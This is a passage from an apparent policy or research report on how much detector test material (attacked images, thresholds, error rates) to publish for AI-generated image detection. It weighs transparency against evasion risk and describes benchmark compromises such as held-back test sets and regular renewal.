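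Researchers and vendors disagree about how much of the test material should be public. The strongest argument for publishing everything is that nobody can check an FNR without the images and the threshold. If the test is secret, a vendor can pick a weak attack or a convenient set of photographs without outsiders noticing. Public images also let a small laboratory test a detector when it lacks the computing time to produce its own attacks, which was the purpose of RAID. The European Commission's (2026) study of audio found that commercial watermarks are hard to compare because companies often keep technical details private and there is no common benchmark. Fritz adds the standard security argument that a method should remain secure when attackers know how it works.

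The first argument against publishing attacked images is that developers can then train on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect images from the web. Suppose a detector misses 60% of new attacked images but only 5% of those it has trained on. If half the test images were in its training data, the measured FNR would be 32.5%, although the detector would still miss 60% of the new attacked images that operators receive.

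Published material can also help evaders. Published images that currently get past a commercial detector show which alterations work, and somebody can train a tool to imitate them. Publishing the threshold helps an attacker who has a copy of the detector but cannot query the live system. In the normal-curve example, a typical synthetic image scores 3. An attacker who knows that the threshold is 2.33 has to lower the score by 0.67. One who knows only that the FPR is between 1% and 5% has to allow for a threshold as low as 1.64 and lower the score by 1.36, about twice as much, which will usually cause more visible damage to the image.

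This protection is weak if the public can query the detector, because an attacker can see from each verdict whether the image has passed. The Code requires such access for marked content that may reach the general public. It also directs signatories to protect the detector where uncontrolled access could compromise the marks, and it encourages query rate limits. Fritz mentions the stricter option of restricting detection to platforms and, on request, law enforcement, but warns that this would reduce outside scrutiny.

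Because images that defeat a deployed product put it at risk, testers have good reason to delay publishing them until the vendor has had time to respond. That risk does little to justify withholding the FNR, which gives an evader almost no practical help. Attacks on research detectors with public parameters need less caution, since anyone with the skill can already produce them. A tester can also describe a threshold by its FPR and calibration photographs without printing its value, so a laboratory with authorised access can still reconstruct it.

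Several compromises are already in use. The NTIRE organisers held back most of the strongest generators for the later stages of their competition. NIST gives teams the test images without the answers and forbids tuning detectors on those images or inspecting them by eye. These rules rely partly on trust, and teams can still learn about the images from their scores. With 1,000 synthetic images and a true FNR of 30%, the best-scoring of 20 equally good versions of a detector would appear about 2.7 percentage points better than it is, if their errors were independent. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this effect. NIST's final report will also leave out the teams' names, which may encourage companies to take part but prevents buyers from matching results to products.

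Another compromise is regular renewal, as in the *MNW benchmark* (2025). Yu and colleagues repeatedly search news outlets, fact-checking sites and social media for new cases, and reviewers verify the evidence for each image. The collection has 600 AI-generated or edited images and 638 genuine photographs. For 37% of the AI images, at least three quarters of the detectors they tested classified the image as real. Renewal makes old training data less useful, but FNRs from different versions are no longer directly comparable, because a higher FNR may come from harder images rather than a worse detector. Running an unchanged older detector on each new version helps to separate the two causes.

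Testers could also make two sets of attacked images with the same method, publish one and keep the other private. If a later version of the detector missed 20% of the public set and 45% of the private one, most of the 25-point gap would probably come from training on the published images. Testers would then report the private result.
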